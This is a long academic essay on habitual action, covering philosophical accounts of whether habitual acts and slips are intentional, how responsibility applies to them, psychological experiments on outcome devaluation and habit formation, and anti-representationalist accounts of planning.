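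Pollard finds the beginnings of this idea in Aristotle and the twentieth-century philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He illustrates it with Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill. Gravity moves the car, and the driver may never touch the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. Frankfurt thought that the driver still guides the car, because he is ready to intervene if necessary. In the 2002 work, Pollard called habitual behaviour action but declined to call it intentional, because he thought the usual analyses of intentional action were biased against habit. Douskos reports that Pollard later treated habitual acts as typically intentional.

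Di Nucci uses Frankfurt's idea to replace the causal theory. He denies that we can define action by causes with the right content, though he doesn't deny that people have beliefs and intentions, or that these may be among the causes of what they do. On his view, control can't itself be something the agent does, because defining action in terms of control would then be circular. The coasting driver is a useful example because he has control without exercising it.

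Bermúdez and Felletti describe a counterexample by the philosopher Lieke Asma. A patient regularly goes to physiotherapy, where the therapist moves her arm up and down. The movement is part of a habit of hers, and she can stop it whenever she likes, but she is not raising her arm. At most, she is letting the therapist raise it. Being able to intervene therefore does not seem enough to make a movement one's own action.

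It also leaves Maria's purpose unclear. She would have braked for a cyclist and corrected a skid, so she was guiding the car as it turned left. But she would also have turned round at once if she had remembered that she had moved. Her readiness to intervene shows that she was driving, but we can't say whether she drove to the old house on purpose without knowing what she was trying to do.

### Douskos on habit and skill

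Douskos argues that both sides have failed to separate habit from skill. A skill explains how someone does something, whereas a habit explains why she does it. Being good at the lyre does not explain why a musician is playing now, but a habit of playing after breakfast might. The same act can involve both. When a woman ties her shoelaces before work, skill explains how she makes the bow, and her morning routine explains why she is tying them.

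The causal theory has a better answer for skill than for habit. Randolph Clarke, who defends the theory, holds that an intention to tie one's shoelaces sets off lower-level processes that control the fingers. Each pull on the lace is then intentional, even though the person has no separate intention to make it. Markos Valaris objects that the intention may also raise her heart rate, and she does not raise it intentionally. But even if Clarke can exclude the heartbeat, his account needs an intention to tie the laces. Douskos thinks that when someone wakes up and heads for the bathroom to rinse her face, habit can start the whole activity without an intention.

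Clarke replies that people can acquire intentions without deliberating. In his example, Sam has a policy of shaving on workdays because he wants to look clean-shaven. When he finishes breakfast, he forms an intention to shave out of habit, and that intention guides his shaving. Ellen Fridland similarly argues that people brush their teeth because of automatic intentions, since they don't do it by accident. Douskos points out that this inference holds only if the causal theory is true.

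Douskos has three objections to such intentions. One is that they would make slips intentional. If habit had given Maria an intention to drive to the old house, she would have driven there intentionally, which he thinks is clearly false. The intention would also have conflicted with her decision to go to the new house. Philosophers usually hold that part of an intention's function is to fit with the agent's other intentions and beliefs.

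A causal theorist could reply that habit gave Maria only an intention to turn left. Douskos accepts that a driver who slips acts intentionally under a description such as "turn left here". He also allows that people form conflicting intentions through false beliefs or wishful thinking, and it isn't obvious why they could not also form them through inattention.

Another objection is that there is no principled limit to how many of these intentions we should posit. If an automatic intention starts each step of Sam's morning routine, an automatic intention could equally start each finger movement when he types a word. If automatic finger movements need no intentions of their own, then automatic dressing and shaving don't seem to need them either. But then the routine loses its structure of means and ends, and we can no longer say that Sam gets dressed in order to go to work. A causal theorist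 might draw the line at steps that a person can decide to skip or reorder. Sam can easily decide to dress before he shaves, but he can't practically decide on each finger movement. This is a reasonable limit, but it doesn't show that an intention actually precedes each step.

Finally, Douskos argues that policies like Sam's cannot account for all habits. A man who has resolved to give up sugar may still intentionally put some in his tea, against his own policy. Someone else may always shave his right cheek first without having noticed that he does. People usually know their own policies, but others often know their habits better than they do. This is a strong objection to replacing habits with policies, but a weaker one to Davidson's original theory, on which the man may add sugar because he likes sweet tea, whatever he has resolved.

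### Amaya's argument from slips

Santiago Amaya thinks slips can be intentional, and he uses them to argue that an intentional action need not be guided by a belief. As Bermúdez and Felletti describe his view, a person can carry out an intention in two ways. Someone who intends to get home can rely on her belief that a certain road leads there, or on a habit that links the intention to a usual way of fulfilling it.

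When belief and habit agree, it is hard to tell which one is guiding the action, but in Maria's slip they conflict. She intends to go home and believes that her home is now across town, yet she takes a left turn that doesn't lead there. She signals, waits for a gap and steers into the correct lane, so the turn isn't an accident like the slackening of the climber's grip in Davidson's example. It is also related to her intention, since she would not have turned left there if she had been driving to the airport and thinking about the route. She has therefore acted with an intention and in a controlled way, but contrary to her belief about where her home is.

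Amaya also thinks the habit helps make sense of the action. Maria's left turn succeeded about 1,100 times, which is good evidence that it was a sensible way to get home. Repeated success can make a habit a reasonable default, much as repeated observations support a belief. The default is now out of date, but her turn still has a rational structure because she is trying to achieve something by a method her experience supported.

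The causal theorist can respond that Maria has two conflicting beliefs, and that the old one still guides her driving. But a belief usually affects many kinds of behaviour. If she still believed she lived at the old house, we would expect her to have her post sent there or invite friends to dinner there, but she does neither. A belief that affects only what she does at one set of traffic lights is hard to distinguish from a habit of turning left there.

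Douskos and Amaya can both be right about Maria. Douskos says she did not intentionally drive to the old house, and Amaya says she intentionally followed the usual route, even though she would have preferred not to. The same drive can be intentional under one description and not under the other. Suppose a fallen tree blocks her old street. If she works out another way to the old house without noticing her mistake, this suggests that the house itself has become her destination. If she stops and remembers the move, she was probably just following the route.

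Amaya's argument is strong evidence against the claim that a belief about the right means must guide every intentional action. It leaves room for a weaker causal theory, on which an intention to go home causes the drive home and habit determines the details. But as Bermúdez and Felletti point out, not every habitual action carries out an intention the agent already has. The weaker theory doesn't explain habitual acts that begin without one, such as going to rinse one's face after waking up.

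### Kalis and Ometto's Anscombean answer

Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, reject the causal requirement altogether. They think habit looks like a problem because people mistakenly assume that practical reasoning must happen before the action, and that an agent is aware of her reasons only if she is attending to them.

Kalis and Ometto explain a person's reasons by showing how each thing she does is a means to a further end. A cook grabs an onion because she is chopping onions, chops them because she is making risotto, and makes risotto because she is preparing Christmas dinner. She knows this throughout without having to say it to herself, just as people know many facts they are not currently thinking about. If someone asks why she is grabbing the onion, she can answer without observing herself or guessing at a cause. In their view, this knowledge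 is part of what makes her behaviour intentional, so it does not have to be a separate event that causes the behaviour.

Kalis and Ometto also criticise causal theorists who say that a habitual agent acts on reasons she is not conscious of. These theorists still have to exclude cases like that of the climber, whose desire makes him lose his grip, from counting as intentional action. Kalis and Ometto argue that the usual way to do this is to require the agent to reason from her attitudes or to be conscious of them as reasons. But these theorists say that habitual action involves neither. This is a real difficulty, but a causal theorist may be able to answer it. She could instead exclude the climber on the grounds that his hands would not have adjusted if the rope had been sticky, whereas habitual movements usually do adjust in this way.

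Critics of the Anscombean view also point out that people often give false explanations of what they do. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and then described differences in quality that did not exist. Kalis and Ometto reply that the shoppers were wrong about the stockings but right about what they were doing, which was choosing the pair that seemed best. This reply accounts for the shoppers' immediate aim, but not for the case of someone who says she is telling a friend a painful truth for the friend's own good when she is really doing it out of spite.

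Kalis and Ometto discuss a runner who reaches for her shoes at nine every morning, and one day does so even though she has injured her knee. They think she still reaches for the shoes intentionally, because at that moment she can say she is going for a run. She is surprised to remember the injury, not to find her hand on the shoes. By contrast, they mention Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who reportedly marched away from their plane in perfect formation. If the soldiers did not know they were marching in formation, they did not do so intentionally.

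Maria's drive fits this account well. If a passenger had asked why she was turning left, she could have said that she was going home. That was her reason for turning, even though the turn was now a bad way to get there. If the passenger had asked why she was driving to her old house, she would have been astonished. So she turned left intentionally but drove to the old house unintentionally. Anscombe accounted for such mistakes by comparing an intention to a shopping list. If a man has butter on his list and comes home with margarine, he does not fix the mistake by changing the list. Likewise, Maria's intention was correct, but she failed to carry it out.

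Bermúdez and Felletti doubt that a purely Anscombean view can explain slips, because an agent who slips doesn't know what she is doing. But Maria is ignorant of what she is doing only under some descriptions. A harder case would be a driver so distracted that she could not say she was turning left. Kalis and Ometto would have to deny that she was intentionally turning left, even though her turn was as controlled as Maria's.

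For habits that start without a prior intention, this view has an advantage over Amaya's. Someone rinsing her face in the morning can say that she is waking herself up, and we need not assume that she first formed an intention to do so. For an ordinary drive home, the causal theorist's explanation remains as plausible as this view's, provided he no longer insists that every turn is caused by a belief.

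### Owens on whether habitual action is free

In the cases so far, the habit serves, or once served, something the agent wanted. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, argues that a person can act intentionally from habit even when she sees nothing good in what she is doing. For example, Sarah meets the author of a book at a party, and he asks what she thought of a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him, improve nothing and embarrass everyone. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him she had some reservations. She chooses what to say without weighing its merits.

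Owens distinguishes such habits from policies. Someone who adopts a policy of running every day has reasons for the whole pattern, such as living longer. If she learns that running is likely to cause a seizure, it no longer makes sense for her to run just because it is her policy. A habit of walking every day can grow out of unrelated choices. She might walk on Monday because it is sunny, on Tuesday to take her mind off work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. Owens thinks the habit can still make sense of her walk after all the original reasons have gone, because it never depended on a single reason.

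Owens argues that an agent who acts from habit is still free, because she can control whether she does so by forming a view about the habit itself. Sarah tells the truth intentionally because she would not let the habit stop her from deliberating if she thought truthfulness had no value. She need not ask herself at the party whether it has value. But being able to stop is not enough to make a habitual action intentional. A nail-biter may be able to stop once she learns that it disgusts her friends, but Owens denies that she bites her nails intentionally if she never chose to bite them in the first place.

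A causal theorist can accept most of what Owens says about Sarah. Davidson's list of attitudes that can supply reasons includes moral views and social conventions as well as desires. Sarah values honesty and believes that it is honest to tell the author what she thinks, so she seems to have a reason of the kind Davidson described. Owens would object that valuing a trait doesn't commit her to seeing any value in showing it on this occasion. But most people who value honesty for its own sake would count an answer's honesty in its favour. The example is therefore better evidence that people can act without expecting any benefit than that they can act without any belief or desire moving them.

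Owens's account hardly applies to Maria's case, and he does not intend it to, since he sets aside what he calls automatic routines, such as probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue. Maria originally chose her route for good reasons, but she does not think it is valuable for its own sake, and she made no choice at the lights on Tuesday. She was free in the more limited sense that nothing would have prevented her from going straight on if she had thought about it.

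### Responsibility for habitual action

Suppose that while Maria was driving to the old house, her son was waiting outside the new one without a key. He would reasonably be annoyed with her. Pollard takes such reactions seriously as a guide to responsibility, an approach he borrows from P. F. Strawson, who connected responsibility with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. We don't resent someone for a nervous tic she can't prevent. But a British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry at Calais can't excuse himself by saying it is his habit. On Pollard's view, he and Maria are negligent, because each could have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

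John Fischer and Mark Ravizza deny that responsibility requires the power to do otherwise. They imagine a learner driver, Sally, steering a car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally still seems responsible for the turn. Pollard replies that steering carefully already involves being ready to make corrections. He also argues that an outside agent who is ready to take over makes the circumstances abnormal, so we can learn little about habit from the case. The first reply is more convincing, because people do form habits in cars with instructors beside them.

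In later work that Bermúdez and Felletti describe, Douskos argues that nobody has yet explained responsibility for habitual action. Many theories hold people responsible only for what they control and understand to be morally significant at the time, and Maria did not realise she was leaving her son outside. Some philosophers trace responsibility for forgetfulness back to an earlier choice, but Maria did nothing wrong by learning the old route. At most, she could have left a note on the steering wheel. Others appeal to a capacity to notice that the person had but did not use, which is close to Pollard's view. Douskos concludes that neither approach works for habits. But if we had to reject both, it would be hard to explain why we excuse someone with a tic and not a driver who wasn't paying attention.

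People can be responsible for a slip whether or not it was intentional, so we cannot settle the disagreement between Douskos and Amaya by asking whether someone is to blame. But what someone is to blame for depends partly on the descriptions under which the action was intentional. Kalis and Ometto's view implies that Maria did not intentionally abandon her son. Amaya can agree, since abandoning her son and following her usual route are different descriptions of what she did. Her son could fairly accuse her of carelessness but not of cruelty.

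Amaya also gives a much more serious example. In 2009 a transit police officer in Oakland, California, shot and killed Oscar Grant, who was lying face down on a station platform. The officer said he had meant to use his Taser and had drawn his gun by mistake. If that was true, he pulled a trigger on purpose but did not intend to fire a bullet. Amaya stresses that calling this a slip does not excuse it. The jury convicted the officer of involuntary manslaughter.

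## Do experiments show that habits run without goals?

Maria turned left at the traffic lights even though the turn no longer took her home. Psychologists set up similar mismatches in experiments. They train a rat or a person to do something for a reward, make the reward unwanted, and see whether the behaviour stops. If it continues, they usually call it a habit and conclude that the surroundings triggered it and no goal was involved.

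### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two criteria for explaining an animal's act by its beliefs and desires. The act must depend on a belief that it brings about a certain outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. A hungry rat that presses a lever that delivers food may meet both criteria, or the food may only have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat presses without expecting anything. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat stays hungry and the lever keeps delivering food.

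In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue that an animal's success in its natural surroundings cannot show whether it acts for a goal, because evolution makes a lot of behaviour look rational there. To test this, an experimenter has to create conditions in which a normally sensible act no longer makes sense.

To test whether an animal believes that its act brings food, an experimenter can change what the act does. She can deliver food equally often whether or not a rat presses a lever, or she can use an omission schedule, on which the act cancels food that would otherwise have arrived. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual stimulus because food had always followed the stimulus. On an omission schedule, each peck cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon went back to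 pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, then getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, getting food this way restored the pecking. The pigeon seems to peck at whatever signals food, regardless of what pecking achieves.

The experimenter can test for the desire with outcome devaluation. For example, she lets the rat eat the food and then injects the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When she returns the rat to the lever, she delivers no food. If she did, the rat could discover directly that pressing now led to something nasty, and the link between lever and pressing would weaken even if the rat had no desires. In a test without food, a rat that presses less seems to be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is bad.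 The rat need not be aware of doing so. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, suggests that even these two criteria may involve more theory than researchers need.

Heyes and Dickinson do not regard a failed test as conclusive. A researcher might switch rats from hunger to thirst, expecting them to value a sugar solution differently, and find that they work for it just as before. But rats do adjust if they have already drunk the solution while thirsty. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues report that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing unless they had already eaten the food pellets when they were not hungry. Rats apparently have to learn how much an outcome is worth in each state, so a rat that fails the test may still be pursuing an outcome whose new value it has not learned.

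### Extended training in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a test without food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less. Illness in general could not explain the difference, because both groups had developed an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. A drive such as hunger could not explain it either, because it should have made both groups press.

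In 1996 Dickinson and other colleagues tested whether the lever had repelled the rats by reminding them of the spoiled food. They trained rats to push a pole one way for one food and the opposite way for another. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it, although the pole was the same for both.

In the 1981 study, rats with an aversion to the earned food still pressed the lever to some extent. Dickinson later recalled that he and Adams had suspected this remaining pressing was habitual. In 1982 Adams tested whether more training would produce more of it. He had some rats earn food with 100 lever presses and others with 500, then devalued the food. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats trained with 100 presses, but those trained with 500 pressed equally often whether or not the food had lost its value. By the desire criterion, extended training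 had turned a goal-directed act into a habit.

Training is not the only influence, however. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that many studies found no habits even after extensive training. In the 1980s, for example, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained to perform different acts for different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation. But *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats lost their sensitivity within six sessions when each trial began with a lever entering the cage.

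The lecture *Training Effects* describes an experiment in which children aged three and four touched pictures on a screen to play cartoon clips. Some always had two pictures to choose from, while others saw only one at a time. The experimenters then showed one cartoon repeatedly until its novelty wore off. The children who had been given a choice now preferred the picture that played the other cartoon, but the rest, who had earned only ten clips of each kind, touched both about equally. Dickinson's explanation is that an agent that responds constantly never finds out what happens when it doesn't respond, so it stops representing its act as the cause of the outcome. If he is right, an animal can fail a test of desire because it has lost the belief that its act causes the outcome.

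*Stimulus control of habits* provides some of the clearest evidence for a direct link between stimulus and response. Rats learned to press a different lever for each of two stimuli. The experimenters then devalued the food for some of the rats by giving them an aversion to it. When tested without food, these rats still chose the correct lever and pressed it as much as the other rats did. They pressed less once the levers delivered food again, which shows that they disliked the food even though this had not affected their earlier pressing.

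### Stale popcorn

In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and their colleagues gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less when it was stale. Those with a strong habit ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, even though they liked the stale popcorn less. Their hunger and their liking for the popcorn had little effect on how much they ate. But when people with the same habit watched music videos in a meeting room, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. They also ate less of the stale popcorn in the cinema if they had to use their non-dominant hand.

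A greater liking for popcorn among people with the habit can't easily explain this. But the researchers did not create the habits, and people who often eat popcorn at the cinema may differ from others in many ways. To find out whether repetition makes behaviour insensitive to its outcome, experimenters have to randomly assign people to different amounts of training.

### Five failed attempts to create habits

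In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that they had done this. Thirty-one people pressed keys to earn two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. Afterwards, the people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days carried on pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five attempts to produce habits by extended training, all of which failed. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials for each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine. On average, people's responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared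 with 2 points for the wrist that was still connected, and extra training did not make them significantly less selective. An experiment with unpleasant noises used up to 96 trials for each signal, and the people who trained most were no less flexible than those who trained least.

In another experiment, 43 people learned which key to press for each of several symbols to win coins. They practised some pairings 32 times and others 160 times. A "stock market crash" then made certain coins costly to collect, and participants had to respond within a second. They were as good at withholding the well-practised responses as the less-practised ones.

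The remaining two experiments closely copied Tricomi's. In New York, people who trained for one day made about 1,900 key presses on average, and those who trained for three days made about 8,600. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of and more for the other one. A parallel experiment in Amsterdam also failed to show that training produced habits. All five experiments had larger samples than Tricomi's, so it is more likely that her result was a fluke than that they missed an effect as large as the one she reported. They do not rule out a smaller effect, or one that takes months of practice to appear.

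People can also feel their actions becoming more automatic without becoming less sensitive to outcomes. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition did not increase habitual responding, but participants said their responses had become more automatic. Those who reported this more strongly also made more habitual slips.

### Forcing people to answer fast

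Perhaps people in these experiments did form habits but had time to overrule them. Robert Hardwick and his colleagues tested this idea in 2019. People learned which key to press for each of four symbols, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct keys for two of the symbols. People had to press a key on the last of a series of tones. The experimenters controlled how much time people had to prepare by showing the symbol earlier or later before that tone. When people had very little time, those who had trained for four days pressed the old key more often than those who had trained for one session. This difference disappeared when people had more time.

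This is strong evidence that practice affects which response people prepare first. But Hardwick and his colleagues did not devalue any outcome. The people who pressed the old key still wanted to press the correct one, as Maria still wanted to get home. Their errors suggest that people can make a practised response before they use a new belief about how to reach their goal, but not that they had stopped pursuing the goal.

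Other experiments come closer to testing desire. David Luque and his colleagues found that people under time pressure took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value, and that this delay grew with training. So a habit can interfere with a response even when the response is correct. In work published in 2025, Du and Haith found that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more easily than starting it. This suggests why ordinary devaluation tests might miss the interference, since most of them only require people to refrain from responding.

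### Do habits form in a single day?

Eva Pool and colleagues later repeated Tricomi's experiment at several sites, and Rani Gera and colleagues repeated it with participants in a brain scanner. Both teams also found no effect of longer training. But when the researchers grouped people by how much they had adjusted their pressing after eating one snack, most had barely adjusted, even after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task forms habits so quickly that further training makes no difference.

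*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these people still wanted the food. They might have expected to eat it later, or stopped eating before they were full because they wanted to go home. In an earlier experiment, smokers who had smoked as much as they wanted still worked for more cigarettes, knowing they would want them later. Someone who is full can sensibly collect snacks for the same reason.

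To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that earned people money. After training, they announced that one of the two would now lose people money. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 fell into the group that adjusted strongly, including 77% of those who had trained for three days but only 56% of those who had trained for one. If the task formed habits at once, most people should have failed to adjust, and extra training should not have made them more flexible.

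The researchers also found that people adjusted their pressing more when their liking ratings for the two outcomes differed more. The correlation was 0.32 in their own data, and 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the two snack experiments using how far the ratings had changed. These correlations are modest, so ineffective devaluation probably explains only part of why some people kept pressing. The money experiment also changed both the reward and the method of devaluing it, and an explicit warning may encourage people to think about what they are doing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that Hardwick and Luque also gave explicit instructions and still detected habits.

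Their study considerably weakens the claim that one day of key pressing creates a habit. It fits a 2025 review by Buabang and colleagues, which argues that people with enough time and attention can usually suppress a habit that no longer suits them. The best current evidence is that practice makes some responses available sooner. There is much less evidence that laboratory training alone makes people who have time to think keep working for something they know they don't want.

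### Wood and Neal against Kruglanski and Szumowska

Wood and Neal define a habit as a response that the context cues directly and that "does not depend on people's goals and intentions". They accept that goals matter at first. Someone buys popcorn because she wants it, and repetition links eating it with sitting in a cinema. After that, being in a cinema can prompt her to eat popcorn even if it is stale.

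Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that goals drive habitual behaviour throughout. On their view, someone who carries on after devaluation may be pursuing a goal other than the one the experimenter devalued, or may be slow to take account of the change.

*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) gives an example that supports the first of these explanations. In a widely used computer game, people press keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of which are worth points. When experimenters made certain fruits worthless, people often kept pressing for them. But when De Houwer and his colleagues changed the value of the points themselves, people changed what they did. The players had apparently been pursuing points all along, although their pressing looked habitual when only the fruit was considered.

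De Houwer suggests that regular popcorn eaters may similarly want a complete cinema experience, for which even stale popcorn will do. This would explain why they ate less of it in the meeting room. It explains the effect of switching hands less well, because someone can have that experience with either hand. An awkward grip might have made people notice the taste, though, which would fit the idea that they are slow to take account of a change. De Houwer accepts that if further studies don't support the alternative goal, researchers should conclude that the eating is habitual. Otherwise, the claim that some goal must explain the eating would be impossible to refute.

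In the lecture *The Problem of Action meets Habitual Processes*, Butterfill is more dismissive of suggestions of this kind, calling the idea that the popcorn eaters intended to empty the bag "a move of desperation". He thinks the experiment substantially challenges the view that every action must be caused by an intention, since eating popcorn seems to be something people do. A defender of that view could deny that habitual eating is an action, but would need a reason that doesn't assume the view.

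Experimenters could test the two theories by training people to get the same outcome by two acts, one practised thousands of times and the other only a few. They would then turn the outcome into a loss, check that each person knew this, and make everyone respond quickly. If people stopped only the less practised act, slowness to update the outcome's value could not explain the difference, because both acts lead to that outcome. People might still enjoy the practised act for its own sake, so the experimenters would also have to test it in an unfamiliar setting without the usual cue. People who want to perform the act should still want to there, but if the cue triggers it, they should mostly stop. If people instead stopped both acts at the same time once the outcome became a loss, despite the difference in practice, Kruglanski and Szumowska would have the better explanation.

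They could still say that what updates slowly is the value of the act itself, but this would bring them very close to Wood and Neal. Shea (2008) describes a system that stores a value for each act and changes it only after the act has repeatedly failed to bring the reward. Shea contrasts this with a goal-directed system, which encodes which act leads to which outcome. A high stored value for pressing a lever does not stand for food, so it is not a represented goal, even if the value is high only because pressing used to produce food. The two sides would then agree about the mechanism and disagree about whether to call it goal-driven.

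### What insensitivity to devaluation leaves open

When a person or animal keeps responding after an outcome has been devalued, we can conclude at most that the outcome's current value did not control the act. The fruit game shows how easily the person can still have another goal. An act can also have a goal that the agent doesn't represent. Food might be such a goal for a rat that presses a lever only because pressing used to produce food.

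Concluding that the rat represents nothing goes even further beyond the evidence. De Houwer points out that psychologists usually describe a stimulus–response link as joining a representation of the stimulus to a representation of the response. On this description, a habit lacks only a representation of the outcome. An enactivist can object to the word "representation", as in the case of Watt's governor, but the devaluation test can't settle that dispute because both sides predict the same pressing.

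The rat may even represent the outcome. Adams suggested in 1982 that, with long training, rats might stop representing how the food tastes and represent only that something good is coming. Making one taste unpleasant would then not affect their pressing. Peter Holland later proposed that experience of several foods keeps the representation detailed, which would explain why rats that work for two foods stay sensitive to devaluation. The cartoon experiment counts against Holland's proposal as a full explanation, because both groups of children had earned both cartoons by their own acts, but only those who had been able to choose between them responded to the devaluation.

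Success in a devaluation test is much more informative than failure. If a rat falls ill after eating a food and then presses a lever less often for that food, before pressing has produced it again, we have good reason to think that something in the rat connects pressing with the food. Many enactivists would prefer to explain even this without representations, but they would have to explain how an illness that happened away from the lever changes what the rat does when it returns.

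## Can planning be explained without representations?

A man who saves his gnocchi for tomorrow's dinner is responding to something that has not happened yet, unlike a rat that avoids a food because of a past illness. In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) used cases like the man's to make a general objection to anti-representationalists, who want to explain the mind without internal representations. Clark and Toribio introduced the term "representation-hungry" for the abilities involved.

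In "Doing Without Representing?" (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted that simple robots and Watt's governor may work without representations, but pointed out that in these cases the surroundings supply a signal that can guide the behaviour as it happens. Someone thinking about an absent thing, such as a distant city or a holiday she might have taken, has no such signal. Abstract categories raise a different difficulty. The pope's ring, robes and staff look nothing alike, so no signal marks them all as his. Someone who can pick out his belongings therefore seems to need an inner state that stands for what they have in common.

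Other animals have such abilities too. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* quotes Clark and Toribio's example of macaques, which avoid fights with monkeys they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, because she is likely to take the groomer's side. They do this long after the grooming has stopped, so something must connect the past grooming with a possible future fight.

Clark and Toribio complained that anti-representationalists had generalised from a narrow range of examples, but they did not claim that only a representation could make this connection. Facchin, himself an anti-representationalist, therefore reads the objection as an empirical challenge to explain the remaining cases.

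### Imagery as re-enacted perception

Degenaar and Myin argue in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* that the absence of a thing is not in itself a reason to posit a representation of it. They imagine a woman who has to walk round a sideboard to get down her hallway. Someone removes the sideboard, but she is distracted or the lights are off, so she walks the same curve as before. If she did not need to represent the sideboard while it was there, she did not start representing it after it was removed.

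They make a similar argument about abstraction. A small piece of iron will move if you push it, blow on it or hold a magnet near it, but its movement doesn't represent these causes. Likewise, very different objects can produce the same state in someone's brain without that state representing what the objects have in common.

Imagining is harder to explain without representations than walking a familiar curve. Degenaar and Myin draw on theories such as sensorimotor enactivism, which treat seeing as a kind of exploration with the eyes and head. On this view, imagining a red patch means going through part of the routine for seeing one when no patch is there. Some evidence supports this. People who imagine an object make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt their imagery. Degenaar and Myin conclude that if seeing requires no representation,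 imagining may not require one either.

The sideboard is a good counterexample to the claim that responding to something absent always requires a representation, but on Facchin's reading Clark and Toribio never made that claim. The reply is also less convincing for imagery. On the exploration theory, the red patch contributes to seeing because it reflects different light after each movement. When someone imagines the patch, something else has to determine that she is imagining red and not green. A stored routine might do this, but then Degenaar and Myin would have to explain why the routine does not stand in for the patch.

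### Catching the 17.30 train

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, offer a more ambitious answer. They hold that what an object affords depends on the skills available in a "form of life", meaning a community's regular ways of doing things. Someone who has grown up with these practices is ready for several affordances at once, some of them a long way off. For example, she switches her phone to silent when she enters a library, before she reaches the reading rooms.

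Kiverstein and Rietveld's main example is a man who wants to be home in time for dinner with his family. He looks at his watch, leaves the office, locks the door and takes his usual route to the station, where he catches the 17.30 train. The train is absent at two in the afternoon, but he deals with it through a series of things that are present. They argue that he never has to break off from his surroundings and reason about a mental stand-in for the train.

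However, being in contact with one's surroundings does not make a task less representation-hungry. Facchin mentions someone walking round a supermarket to buy his favourite beans for tomorrow morning's coffee. He has shelves and packets in front of him the whole time, but he is there because of a cup of coffee that doesn't exist yet.

Kiverstein and Rietveld also discuss the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro's description of imagining his childhood home, with its Jimi Hendrix poster on the bedroom wall. In their view, he pretends to perceive the room by getting ready to act as he would if the poster were there, without carrying out the actions. Critics object that he would need an internal model of the room to do this. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that his patterns of readiness systematically match the possibilities for action in the world, so he needs no internal model.

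This reply is hard to reconcile with Kiverstein and Rietveld's own definition of representations as states that stand in for absent things and can be inaccurate. Their example is someone who remembers the walls of a childhood home as blue when they were green. If he is now in a state of readiness that suits blue walls, with no blue or green walls in front of him, that state seems to stand in for the walls and to be inaccurate. Kiverstein and Rietveld can insist that readiness belongs to the whole person, but a state of the whole person can still stand in for something absent. They present their proposal as a start and say very little about abstract thought, except that children learn it by taking part in conversation.

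In *Distal Engagement*, Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin share this general approach but find a gap in it. A clock and a timetable can guide someone to a tram only if he already intends to catch it. At five o'clock, the man could use the same watch, door and street to get to a pub. The account explains how each step leads to the next, but not why he heads home rather than to the pub.

### A beach holiday in April

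Schlosser thinks this gap is the most serious problem for anti-representationalists. Suppose you decide in January to go on holiday in April, somewhere with beautiful beaches, but have not chosen a country, a date or a means of transport. Schlosser grants, for the sake of argument, that Degenaar and Myin can explain thought about the absent and the abstract, which would include your thinking about April in January. But that would not explain how your decision governs what you do in February and March, when your circumstances have changed and you are mostly thinking about other things.

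A plan also has to guide further planning. You choose an island, then a week, then a flight, and each choice has to fit the ones before it. And a plan has to be fairly stable. Schlosser, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that someone committed to a plan does not reconsider it without good reason, whereas many desires come and go.

If your decision puts you in a lasting state that represents the holiday, it is easy to see how the decision could have all these effects. Schlosser argues that none of the available alternatives could explain them. Affordances can't, because they belong to the present situation. Your office in February affords phoning, typing and making tea, but which of these has any connection to a beach holiday depends on what you decided in January.

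Re-enactment might explain how people go back over their reasons, but they don't usually need to. Someone who gets up at five to catch a plane does not have to remind herself why she is travelling.

Habits can't explain planning, because plans can be new. Hardly anyone could have a habit of taking Master's degrees, but many people plan to take one and then do. Even if you get up, call a taxi and board a plane out of habit, you may never have combined these acts to go on holiday alone.

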